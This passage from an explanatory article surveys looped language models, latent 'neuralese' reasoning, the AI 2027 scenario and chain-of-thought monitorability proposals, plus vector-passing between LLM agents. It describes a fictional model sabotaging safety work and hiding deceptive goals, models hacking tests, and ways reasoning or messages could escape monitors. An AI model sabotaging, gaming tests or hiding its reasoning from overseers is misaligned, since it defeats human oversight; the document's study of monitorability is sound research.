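3. A block of four layers takes in the state and the input vector and produces a new state. It then runs again on the new state and the same input vector.
4. After the last loop, two closing layers turn the state into probabilities for the next word.

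With *r* loops, a token passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers. That is 8 layers for one loop and 132 for 32 loops.

An old method for finding square roots has the same structure. To find √2, start with any positive guess and replace it with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.4142. Starting from 3, it gives 1.833, 1.462, 1.4150 and 1.4142. The rule never changes, the starting point hardly matters, and later rounds change the guess less and less. The rule needs the original number, 2, in every round, as Huginn's block needs the input vector in every loop.

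Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's states followed similar paths from different random starting points. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reports that a small model that solves Sudoku by repeatedly refining its answer did much worse without information about where it started. Such puzzle models have as few as 7 million parameters, and Ge and Liao leave open whether the results carry over to language.

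### Training with a random number of loops

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops in training so that they could choose it when using the model. For each training step, they drew the number at random, with an average of 32. Most draws were below the average, but a few were far above it.

Backpropagation through every loop would need a lot of memory, because the software has to store each loop's results. So the researchers sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops. This still corrected the opening layers, since their output enters every loop. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) describes this kind of shortcut as the common way to train looped language models.

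Huginn was trained on about 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics, using up to 4,096 graphics processors on the Frontier supercomputer. Two earlier attempts failed. In one, the loops mixed the tokens' vectors until they were identical. In the other, the block learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Changes to the normalization steps and a lower learning rate fixed both problems.

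### What more loops add

The scores below come from MMLU and two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ. Guessing would get 25% on each.

| Loops | Layers per token | ARC-Easy | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

On GSM8k, the arithmetic test from the Coconut experiments, Huginn answered none of the problems correctly with one loop and 34.8% with 32. It also wrote out its working, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters and five times as much training data, scored 61.9%.

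The low scores in the top rows exaggerate the benefit of looping, because Huginn almost never ran with so few loops in training. A fairer baseline is a matching model that Geiping and colleagues trained with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens each, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8k and the single-pass model scored 1.8%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall, the looped model's relative advantage was smaller, at 80.6% to 73.2%. But the looped model did many times more computation for each token, so this comparison can't show whether looping works better than spending the same computation on more layers.

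Some tasks benefit from more loops than others. On a harder set of ARC questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question. It leveled off at about 20 loops with one worked example in the prompt, and at about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra loops to extract more information from the examples.

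Huginn can also stop looping early, although nobody trained it to do so. The researchers ended the looping once successive loops produced nearly identical predictions. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics questions. Stopping early barely lowered the model's score on a conversation test (5.56 instead of 5.63).

For many tokens, the state settles, as in the square-root example. For others, it keeps circling, as it did for the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette. For still others, it drifts steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues speculate that the model could use this drift to count loops.

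### More steps, but little more room for knowledge

A model stores what it knows in its weights, and looping adds no weights. To test how looping affects memorization, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies that included details such as a person's birth date, university and employer. Models that ran their layers once and models that ran them four times both memorized about 2 bits per parameter.

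The same researchers then tested calculation. The models had to work out expressions such as 5 × 6 + 4 and give the remainder after division by 23 (here 34 − 23 = 11), without writing any steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, they scored as follows:

| Model | Layers run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, one pass | 2 | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, six loops | 12 | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, four loops | 12 | 92.2% |
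| 6 layers, two loops | 12 | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, one pass | 12 | 34.8% |

The task is close to ideal for looping because it requires few facts and many repetitions of the same operation. A model that reused its layers even did better on this task than one with 12 different layers.

Looping helps less with ordinary text. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained looped and ordinary models of many sizes and measured how well they predicted text. They found that running a block *r* times helps about as much as multiplying its parameters by *r*^0.46. Running a block four times is therefore like making it about 1.9 times as large (4^0.46 ≈ 1.9). The exponent would be 1 if loops were as good as new layers, and 0 if they added nothing.

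In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. These figures fit the formula if about 190 million of the parameters are in the repeated block. The other 220 million count once, so the model's effective size is 220 + 1.9 × 190, or about 580 million. Its training computation is that of an ordinary model with 220 + 4 × 190, or nearly a billion, parameters.

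Other comparisons favor looping for reasoning but not for knowledge. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that in earlier research, looped models did about as well as ordinary ones on reasoning tasks but much worse on memorization. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of layers run, so going from 4 layers to 8 helps about as much as going from 24 to 48.

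### Later looped models

Most of the larger models that followed Huginn use far fewer loops:

| Model | Distinct layers | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (February 2025) | 8 | 32 on average | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B (October 2025) | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B (October 2025) | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie-20B-A2B (July 2026) | 27 | 2 | 54 |

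Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance and several universities built two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. They started with eight loops, but training became unstable and they reduced the number to four.

The smaller Ouro scored 82.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 59.6% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 73.2%. Looping may not explain all of Ouro's advantage in mathematics, because its later training stages included a lot of mathematics and worked answers. Ouro also doesn't save computation, because four passes through its layers take about as much arithmetic as one pass through an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters.

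Ouro got worse when it ran more loops than it had in training. A version of the larger Ouro model that had learned to write out its reasoning scored 19.0% on olympiad problems with one loop, 68.6% with two, 75.6% with three and 76.4% with four. Its score fell to 39.3% with eight loops. Huginn still worked with 64 loops, probably because its training had included a wide range of loop counts.

Ouro has a learned "exit gate" that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. Suppose these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three loops. The chance of having stopped is 0.2 after one loop, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84 after three. If the user sets a threshold of 0.7, the model stops after the third loop. With an average of 2.5 loops, the smaller Ouro scored 66% on MMLU, slightly below its score with all four loops. But Raschka points out that the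 released software runs every loop before choosing which result to use, so stopping early saves no computation.

Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers found a third pass improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable. Loopie, described in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), combines two loops with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks, here 8 of 128. Geiping and colleagues had proposed this combination because experts add room for knowledge and loops add computation steps.

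Developers can also add loops to an existing model. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) converted an ordinary model with half a billion parameters and trained it to do one step of a task in each loop. The model stayed at least 70% accurate on tasks of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times as many as it was trained on. But Nanbeige's developers got better results by training with loops from the start.

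*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that loops take no space in the text, unlike written steps or Coconut's vectors. But each loop delays the next word, and the KV cache grows with the number of loops because standard software stores separate keys and values for each one, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). Zhu and colleagues cut this memory to a quarter for Ouro by keeping only the last loop's keys and values while the model wrote its answer. Its GSM8k score was almost unchanged, at 78.9%. Keeping only the first loop's keys and values reduced the score to 18.7%.

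### Looping within a token and passing vectors between tokens

All these models normally write a word when their loops end, and the cache still can't carry results from later layers back to earlier layers. If a 100-layer model runs all its layers four times, its hidden computation between one word and the next is at most 400 layers deep, however long the text becomes.

Coconut removes this limit by using vectors in place of words. Each new position starts from the final layer's output at the previous one, so 1,000 positions in a 100-layer model allow 100,000 layers of sequential computation without any text. The design doesn't require the model to write anything before it answers. This is why people concerned about hidden reasoning focus more on recurrence between tokens than on looping within one. The distinction also matters for judging unconfirmed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a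 looped transformer.

Some variations of looping also pass a vector from one token to the next. Geiping and colleagues tried starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, which saved one or two loops on average. But Huginn ends up in much the same state wherever it starts, so the vector probably carries little information that affects the answer.

Ouro's memory-saving trick makes something similar possible. If the cache holds only results from the fourth loop, the model can read them during its first loop on the next token, so results from the last loop feed into the first without being turned into a word. In principle, the chain of hidden steps could then grow with the length of the text. Ouro learned to predict text without this shortcut, so it hasn't been trained to use it for long reasoning.

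### Why recurrence between tokens slows training

An ordinary transformer can train on every token of a text at once. A 100-layer model processes a 1,000-token text in 100 rounds of computation, one per layer, and each round covers all 1,000 tokens. Looping the whole model four times takes 400 rounds, but each round still covers every token.

If each token needs the final vector of the one before, the second token can't start until the first has passed through all 100 layers. The same text now takes 100,000 rounds, each covering a single token. The total arithmetic is about the same as for the ordinary model, but the processors are fast only when they can do much of it at once. AI 2027, a forecast quoted in *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, guesses that leading companies had not adopted this kind of recurrence because the performance gain was too small to justify the inefficiency.

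The forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* calls this the "parallelism trade-off" and says it matters much less in the later stage of training, when models learn from rewards. In that stage the model has to generate its own text one token at a time anyway, and the reward usually applies to the whole answer. A developer could therefore train an ordinary transformer on text and add recurrence between tokens afterwards, as Hao and colleagues did with Coconut. The post predicts that this approach will become more attractive as companies devote a larger share of their computing power to the later stage, but notes that it had not yet worked at scale.

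## The AI 2027 forecast and the case for and against giving up written reasoning

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagined a company that adds this kind of recurrence to its best model. They wrote the scenario month by month, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and intended it as a prediction, not a recommendation. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

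### The breakthrough of March 2027

In the story, a company called OpenBrain has thousands of copies of its model Agent-2 working as automated researchers. In March 2027 the copies help OpenBrain develop "neuralese recurrence and memory", which the company builds into a new model, Agent-3. The recurrence works like Coconut's feedback, and Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrate it with a figure from the Coconut paper.

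Earlier agents in AI 2027 keep notes as text, while Agent-3 keeps bundles of vectors. Some bundles are for a single task, and others are shared by all the agents that work for one person or company, or in one kind of job. This memory goes beyond Coconut, which uses its vectors only for the question at hand. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare an ordinary language model to a person with short-term memory loss, who can solve a math problem only by constantly writing thoughts on paper and reading them back.

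OpenBrain's researchers can no longer follow the model's reasoning by reading it, so they have to ask the model to summarize its thoughts or examine the vectors with limited tools. The company relies on older models to monitor newer ones, but this also starts to fail. By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, whose goals conflict with its own. Agent-3 can understand Agent-4's vectors no better than people can understand Agent-3's.

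The researchers find signs of this. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Probes, small programs trained to detect particular patterns in a model's vectors, indicate that Agent-4 is processing ideas about deception and takeover. But the probes also raise false alarms, a rival company is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial. The researchers can therefore partly interpret the vectors, but they lack evidence clear enough to justify risking OpenBrain's lead. A plan written in English might have provided it.

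The story has two endings. In the more hopeful one, OpenBrain slows down and builds Safer-1, a model whose goals are still wrong but which people can control because it reasons in English, according to an excerpt in *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*. Co-author Scott Alexander stresses this choice in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He hopes that researchers who debate whether to adopt neuralese will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story.

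AI 2027 allows for other routes to the same outcome. Developers might train models to reason in efficient artificial languages, or train their written reasoning to look good until the models can hide messages in harmless-looking English. The forecast also accepts that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which it says would make bad goals much easier to notice and the story more optimistic.

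### How the meaning moved

*AI 2027* uses "neuralese" mainly for vectors that a model passes to itself, not for messages between agents. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the name because the vectors would probably be hard for people to interpret, the same difficulty that led Andreas and colleagues to build a translator.

The older meaning of neuralese also applies in AI 2027, because the agents send vectors to each other. As Astral Codex Ten points out, this prevents researchers from monitoring the agents' conversations, not just their reasoning.

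Others may have used the word for private reasoning before 2025, but later writers often take this meaning from the scenario. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a forum post about AI policy, for example, refers to "neuralese" from AI 2027. By September 2026 the newer meaning had reached publications for general readers. In *Neuralese Recurrence*, an article on the website Disabled World, Langtree (2026) defines the term as a model feeding its internal state back into itself and mentions agents' messages only as the word's original use.

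### What the bandwidth estimate leaves out

*AI 2027* estimates that feeding back the residual stream could transmit "over 1,000 times more information" than writing a token. The estimate compares the capacity of one vector with that of one token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, and each number in a vector holds 16 bits, so a vector of 1,038 numbers holds about 1,000 times as much as a token (1,038 × 16 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 1,000). Residual streams in large models contain several thousand numbers, so the estimate is conservative as a comparison of capacities.

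But a model may use only a small part of that capacity. If it responds the same way to 0.5012 and 0.5013, for example, the last digit conveys nothing. Coconut solved fewer arithmetic problems than the version of GPT-2 that wrote out its steps, even though Coconut had nearly 190 times the capacity. The written steps took about 25 tokens per problem, which can carry at most 390 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, while Coconut's six vectors of 768 numbers each can hold 73,728 bits. Lack of capacity clearly wasn't the cause of Coconut's lower score, but its difficult training may have been.

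Tokens also carry less information than their maximum, because the next one is often easy to predict. Comparing the capacities of tokens and vectors therefore can't show how much more information a model would pass on if it used vectors.

The estimate also leaves out the KV cache, which already passes vectors from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a model has 80 layers, stores 2,000 numbers per layer for each token, and has a residual stream of 8,000 numbers. Each token leaves 160,000 numbers in the cache. Feeding back the residual stream adds 8,000, an increase of 5%.

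Serial depth is a better argument for neuralese than bandwidth. Those 8,000 numbers can still matter a great deal because they go from the last layer back to the first, which the cache doesn't allow. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this point just before their calculation. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* similarly notes that hidden reasoning in an ordinary transformer can already extend over a whole chain of thought, as long as it stays shallow.

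### Why developers might switch

The same post, which collects six arguments for a switch and seven against, defines neuralese by serial depth. A model qualifies if it can do more than 10,000 major operations in sequence, such as multiplying by a matrix of weights, without passing through text that people can understand. Qwen3-235B, which the author believes was the deepest open model of 2025, has 94 layers with five such operations each, or 470 per token. It would have to feed its vectors back at least 21 times in a row to qualify. Coconut, the best-known neuralese experiment, falls well short of the threshold, with 84 layers of sequential computation, or about 420 operations.

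One argument for giving up written reasoning is that a model loses information whenever it reduces a vector to a word. The usual reply is that words may preserve the distinctions that matter. Starting again from a single word might also help the early layers specialize, because they don't have to handle everything the last layer produced. *13 Arguments* responds with the researcher Eric Drexler's point that it would be strange if the best medium for machines that can use rich vectors were symbols for the sounds of human speech.

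The post also discusses evidence from human thinking, but there is little of it. Albert Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no part in his thought, and a 2015 study of 11 patients found no link between impaired inner speech and attention. The study measured inner speech only by a silent rhyming test. Most people, though, rely heavily on words and often write down their thoughts to work through a problem.

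Efficiency is a more practical reason to switch. If a few vectors can replace a page of working, the model answers sooner and at lower cost. But a useful model still has to write essays, emails and code, and translating its internal concepts into text takes effort if they are far from human ones. If they are close, there is less to gain from avoiding words.

The case for neuralese grows stronger as training on rewards takes up a larger share of computation. Until recently, according to *13 Arguments*, companies used about 100 times as much computation for learning from text as for training on rewards, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply equal amounts. Suppose that neuralese halves the computation needed for training on rewards. A company that uses 100 units on text and 1 on rewards would save half a unit out of 101, or 0.5%, while a company that uses 100 on each would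 save 50 out of 200, or 25%. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied on this trend when they forecast that neuralese would look much more worthwhile by April 2027.

The calculation assumes that the method works at scale, but as the post points out, researchers had known for 30 years that recurrent training is unstable and had not found an easy fix. Higher spending on rewards gives researchers more reason to look for a solution, but doesn't guarantee they will find one.

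### Why they might keep written reasoning

Recurrence between tokens makes training slower and more expensive because the model can't process a whole text at once. Companies rarely let a training run last longer than six months, because better chips and methods become available. If each update to the model takes ten seconds, six months allow about 1.6 million updates, but if recurrence makes each update take ten times as long, they allow only 160,000. Using more text per update helps only up to a point. A recurrent model could still end up more capable if it learned more from each example.

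Models can also learn written reasoning more easily, because the text they train on contains many examples of people working through problems in words. Nobody has a comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, from September 2026, gives this as one reason developers can't yet simply let a model loop until it has solved a problem. Developers could convert a model after it has learned from text, as Hao and colleagues did, but the model would have to improve enough to justify the effort.

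Words may also have a technical advantage because they are discrete. Choosing a word can remove a small error in the vector that led to it, much as retyping a page removes the flaws that build up through repeated photocopying. *13 Arguments* suggests that if recurrent models had to learn similar bottlenecks to work reliably, developers would gain less by switching to them.

Readable reasoning also has business value. Customers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use it to improve safeguards. OpenAI, for example, uses written reasoning to train models to follow its safety rules. A commenter on the post adds that developers could correct a mistake in a chain of thought, let the model continue from there, and train it on the improved version. The author replies that neuralese models might learn to inspect their own reasoning, but accepts that this could be much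 harder.

The safety value of readable reasoning is less certain to influence developers, because the company that keeps it loses performance while everyone shares the benefit. *13 Arguments* doubts that companies would accept that loss for long if neuralese turned out to be much more capable. Another commenter expects every company to adopt neuralese once it has a meaningful advantage. Developers might also persuade themselves that switching would sacrifice less safety than it seems. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* argues that monitoring neuralese is not obviously hopeless, since a model might learn to explain another copy's vectors.

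These disagreements depend mostly on how much neuralese would improve performance. If the gain is small, the cost of training and the value of readable text would probably be enough to keep developers from switching, but a large gain would create competitive pressure that is hard to resist without an agreement. The published results don't settle the question, because the methods that reportedly beat written reasoning have not yet been shown to do so at the scale of leading models.

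### What Korbak and colleagues recommended

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Kokotajlo was one of them, as was Anca Dragan, who had co-written *Translating Neuralese* eight years earlier. Korbak and colleagues state that the paper represents their individual views and not necessarily those of their employers, though *13 Arguments* calls it a joint statement by the companies.

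They wanted developers to use monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and flag possible misbehavior. Such monitoring had already worked in some cases. Models that cheated in training or tests had often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A developer could block the actions that followed or examine them more closely.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring written reasoning can work. On hard tasks, a model may need to write because it can't otherwise do enough steps in sequence. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning anyway, from habit. Necessity offers stronger protection than habit, which training could remove or a model could learn to override. But necessity helps only if the dangerous behavior requires long reasoning, which the researchers think likely for many severe risks, such as sabotage that has to avoid detection.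 Even then, a model might write only the harmless part of its reasoning.

The paper warns that models with latent reasoning might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. It cites Coconut and Huginn as designs that allow more serial computation in vectors. Such models would be harder to monitor even if nothing in their training encouraged them to hide their reasoning. The researchers call for experiments on how much harder different designs are to monitor, and on hybrids that use vectors but keep some of the reasoning visible.

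The paper recommends that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in their models' safety reports, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability declines during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version. Despite its warning, the paper does not propose a ban. A developer could still go ahead with a design that lacks a readable chain of thought and explain the decision in the safety report.

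Korbak and colleagues also warn against unconditional promises to preserve written reasoning in its current form. Training a model's reasoning directly makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence, because the model may learn to write what looks acceptable. But such training might also make the model safer, and an unconditional promise would rule it out. In a summary of the paper, they describe monitoring written reasoning as a medium-term measure that might not work for superintelligent systems, even ones that reason in English.

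### Forecasts and proposals for a commitment

When *13 Arguments* was written in 2025, a prediction market gave a 47% chance that the first AIs to transform society would mainly reason in text. Another gave a 91% chance that transformer-based models would still be the best language models in 2026. The second figure is weak evidence about neuralese, because Coconut and Huginn are also transformers. The author was slightly more confident than either market that developers would keep the existing approach, but had no firm opinion on which approach would win in the end.

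Proposals since then have mostly followed Korbak and colleagues in favoring measurement over prohibition. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an inexpensive method in which any capable language model rates how legible a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, recommended in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers publish such evaluations and, other things being equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

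*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to report four things: how natural the written reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model does, how well monitors detect misbehavior, and how much reading the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four.

These tests require a trained model, but a developer can describe a design before training. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their designs allow hidden reasoning or hidden communication between copies of a model. Sheffield and colleagues developed their measure of opaque serial depth to support this proposal.

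A company could make a stricter commitment by promising either that its models will be sufficiently monitorable, by whatever method it likes, or that it won't train neuralese models at all. A commenter in the forum thread *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* prefers the second promise because it is "hard to win a fight when the model is trained". By then the company has spent the money, and its safety staff would have to argue against using a finished product. However, a ban on neuralese models could exclude one that researchers had learned to monitor by other means.

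*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, examined ways to support such coordination, but one of the three had doubts by the time it came out. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, that co-author still leans towards preserving written reasoning but takes seriously the risk that the effort could backfire. The co-author asks researchers to estimate the "monitorability tax", the performance that companies give up by keeping reasoning readable, because its size affects whether an agreement is feasible. The co-author also asks them to reduce this tax and to prepare for neuralese by learning to interpret vectors.

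Some researchers think companies should never give up any monitorability for better performance, because each exception would weaken the norm. Hashim described this view after reports in September 2026 that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra.

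## Language models that pass vectors to each other instead of text

In AI 2027, copies of Agent-3 also send vectors to one another. Researchers have built simpler systems of this kind from open models, whose weights anyone can download. In most of these systems, people built connections between vectors that the models already used, so the models did not have to develop their own code, unlike the agents in the 2017 driving game.

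### From vectors to words and back

Developers often have several language models work on a problem together. For example, one model might make a plan and another carry it out. The models usually exchange text. The sender turns its vectors into words, one token at a time, and the receiver turns the words back into vectors and runs them through its own layers.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed text exchanges between two models of about half a billion parameters each. An exchange took 1.6 seconds on average, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write a message of about 80 tokens. The paper also illustrates how text can lose information. A model that specializes in code sends another model an instruction about where to insert some text, but the instruction doesn't make clear that a certain symbol separates paragraphs, so the text ends up in the wrong place. A fuller instruction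 would have prevented the mistake but taken longer to write.

### Why the vectors don't fit

Copying the sender's vectors straight into the receiver would avoid both conversions, but models trained separately use different coordinates. Suppose model A describes an object with two numbers, the first for how hot it is and the second for how large. Model B's first number is for how small the object is, and its second is for how hot. A hot, fairly small object is (3, −1) in model A and (1, 3) in model B. If B receives (3, −1) unchanged, it will represent the object as very small and slightly cold. Converting every (*x*, *y*) from A to (−*y*, *x*) gives B the correct description.

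Real models are harder to match because their vectors contain thousands of numbers and the models haven't learned exactly the same properties. Their vectors may also differ in length. *Beyond tokens* gives the example of a Llama model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and a Qwen model with vectors of 5,120. Even vectors of equal length may be incompatible. Models can also have different numbers of layers and split the same text into different tokens.

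Fu and colleagues plotted the KV caches of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and found them far apart even though the models belong to the same family. A three-layer network learned to map the larger model's cache into the region of the smaller model's cache. The mapped vectors covered only part of that region, which suggests the larger model's cache did not contain everything in the smaller one's.

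### Cache-to-Cache

Fu and colleagues then built a connector that adds one model's cache to another's. They call the model that supplies the extra information the "sharer" and the one that answers the "receiver". An exchange goes like this:

1. Both models read the same question, and each fills its own KV cache.
2. The software matches their tokens. If the receiver has a single token for "unhappy" and the sharer splits it into "un" and "happy", the software uses the longer piece, "happy".
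3. It also matches their layers, starting from the top. If the receiver has 28 layers and the sharer has 24, the receiver's lowest four get nothing.
4. At each matched layer, a trained network called a "fuser" combines the two models' keys and values. It adjusts the strength of different parts of the result to suit the question.
5. A learned switch at each layer determines whether to add the result to the receiver's cache.
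6. The receiver writes its answer using the altered cache.

Training changes only the fuser and its switches, so the sharer never learns to produce more useful vectors. The receiver predicts the answers to 500,000 training examples, and backpropagation uses the errors to update the fuser.

Adding to the receiver's cache works much better than replacing it. When Fu and colleagues replaced the cache with the mapped one, the receiver averaged 20.7% on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25%. Adding the fuser's output to the original cache raised the average to 44.9%, and adding the switches raised it to 48.0%.

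The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver with three sharers. The tests covered general knowledge, science and Chinese-language exam questions. By itself, the receiver averaged 37.0% accuracy and took about 0.3 seconds per question.

| Sharer | Sharer alone | Text exchange | Cache exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 42.6% (1.21 s) | 48.0% (0.35 s) |
| Llama3.2-1B | 32.4% | 42.4% (0.72 s) | 46.6% (0.47 s) |
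| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.6% | 45.8% (5.69 s) | 48.8% (0.40 s) |

Qwen3-4B-Base did so badly alone because it often failed to follow instructions, which also made its messages long. Cache exchange avoided this problem because the sharer only had to read the question. In another test, the two smallest models swapped roles. Messages in text lowered the new receiver's score on general knowledge from 38.4% to 32.1%, while cache exchange raised it to 43.5%.

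The setup of the comparison favors the cache over text. The researchers told the sharer to write only one sentence of background knowledge and not to answer the question. The cache had no such restriction, and its connector was trained on half a million examples.

Much of the improvement also came without a second model's knowledge. When Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as both sharer and receiver, the average was 46.4%, about 1.5 points below the result with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer. Ordinary training of the receiver on the same data gave 41.5%. Passing a model's own cache through a fuser therefore helped, perhaps for the same reasons as looping.

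The fuser is also large for the models it connects, with 478 million trained parameters compared with the receiver's 596 million. A more elaborate fuser, with Qwen3-4B as the sharer, raised the receiver's score on general knowledge from 35.5% to 62.8%, but Qwen3-4B scored higher alone, at 71.4%.

### Blends of words

An older method needs no trained connector because it uses words as a common reference. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) had two models debate a question over three rounds. At each step, a model sent a blend of word embeddings, weighted by the words' probabilities, instead of choosing one word. Soft Thinking later used the same kind of blend within one model. In the paper's example, a Llama 2 model wrote "9" where the correct digit was "6", whereas a blend would have kept some weight on "6".

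If the two models had different embeddings, the sender averaged the receiver's embeddings, weighted by its own probabilities. This works only when both models have the same vocabulary. The method, called CIPHER, also doesn't reduce the number of generation steps, because the sender produces one vector for each token it would have written.

Two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 85.0% on arithmetic expressions when they exchanged blends and 81.1% when they exchanged text. On the word problems of GSM8K, they scored 66.0% with blends and 64.8% with text, a difference of two or three questions out of 200. Using blends only where the sender was uncertain worked about as well as using them throughout.

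### A vector from the middle of the network

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, had one model send another a single vector from partway through its computation. The sender processes its prompt up to layer 26, and its vector for the last token replaces the receiver's last-token vector at the same layer. The receiver then continues as usual. They chose a fairly late layer after trying 900 combinations of layers. They argue that vectors there hold a lot of information about the prompt, some of which the final layers discard as the model computes its prediction of the next word.

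Their clearest test is a game in which the sender reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver has to name the country Alice is in. With two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the receiver was right 2% of the time without a message, 77% with a text message and 83% with the vector. A single model that saw both prompts scored 86%. The receiver had no other source for the answer, so it must have come from the vector.

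The results on ordinary tests were mixed. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sent vectors to the 8-billion-parameter one, the pair scored 78% on college biology, compared with 71% for a debate in text. On the math test GSM8K, however, the text debate scored higher, 75% to 64%. One vector may be enough to convey a fact but not several steps of working. Sending vectors took less than a quarter of the computation needed to exchange text.

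Ramesh and Li also trained a matrix to convert between the two models' coordinates, using 3,072 ordinary sentences. Using the matrix raised some scores and lowered others. Vectors from Qwen models improved the results of Llama models even without conversion. Ramesh and Li suggest that the receiver still works with another model's vector because it keeps its own vectors for all the earlier tokens, or that different models represent the world in similar ways. The first explanation is also consistent with the receiver making little use of the vector.

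### A memory shared by copies of one model

Copies of the same model have the same coordinates, so they can pass on a whole cache without a connector. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, called LatentMAS. In one arrangement, four copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question and feeds its last vector back to itself, as Coconut does, for up to 80 steps. The software then places the planner's entire cache in front of the critic's. The critic and refiner repeat the process in turn, and only the solver writes text.

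LatentMAS applies a correction that makes these vectors resemble word embeddings, rather than training the model to accept them as Coconut does. The correction is calculated from two tables in the model, one that turns words into vectors and one that turns final vectors into scores for words. It raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points on three tests.

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with agents that played the same roles in text. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy was 93.8% with vectors and 92.3% with text, and using vectors cut written tokens from 2,324 to 860 and run time from 1,739 seconds to 543. With the 4-billion-parameter version, text was slightly more accurate, at 89.8% to 88.2%. Across six general tests and three model sizes, LatentMAS was on average about 1.4 points more accurate and about four times as fast.

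Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the next agent gets the same keys and values it would have computed from the previous agent's vectors. The next agent may not need all of that information.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

In 2026, researchers began to check this with methods like those Lowe and colleagues had recommended for signalling games. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) points out that higher accuracy alone can't show that a receiver used the sender's information. The extra vectors might, for example, let the receiver do more computation, as pause markers seemed to do in the Coconut experiments.

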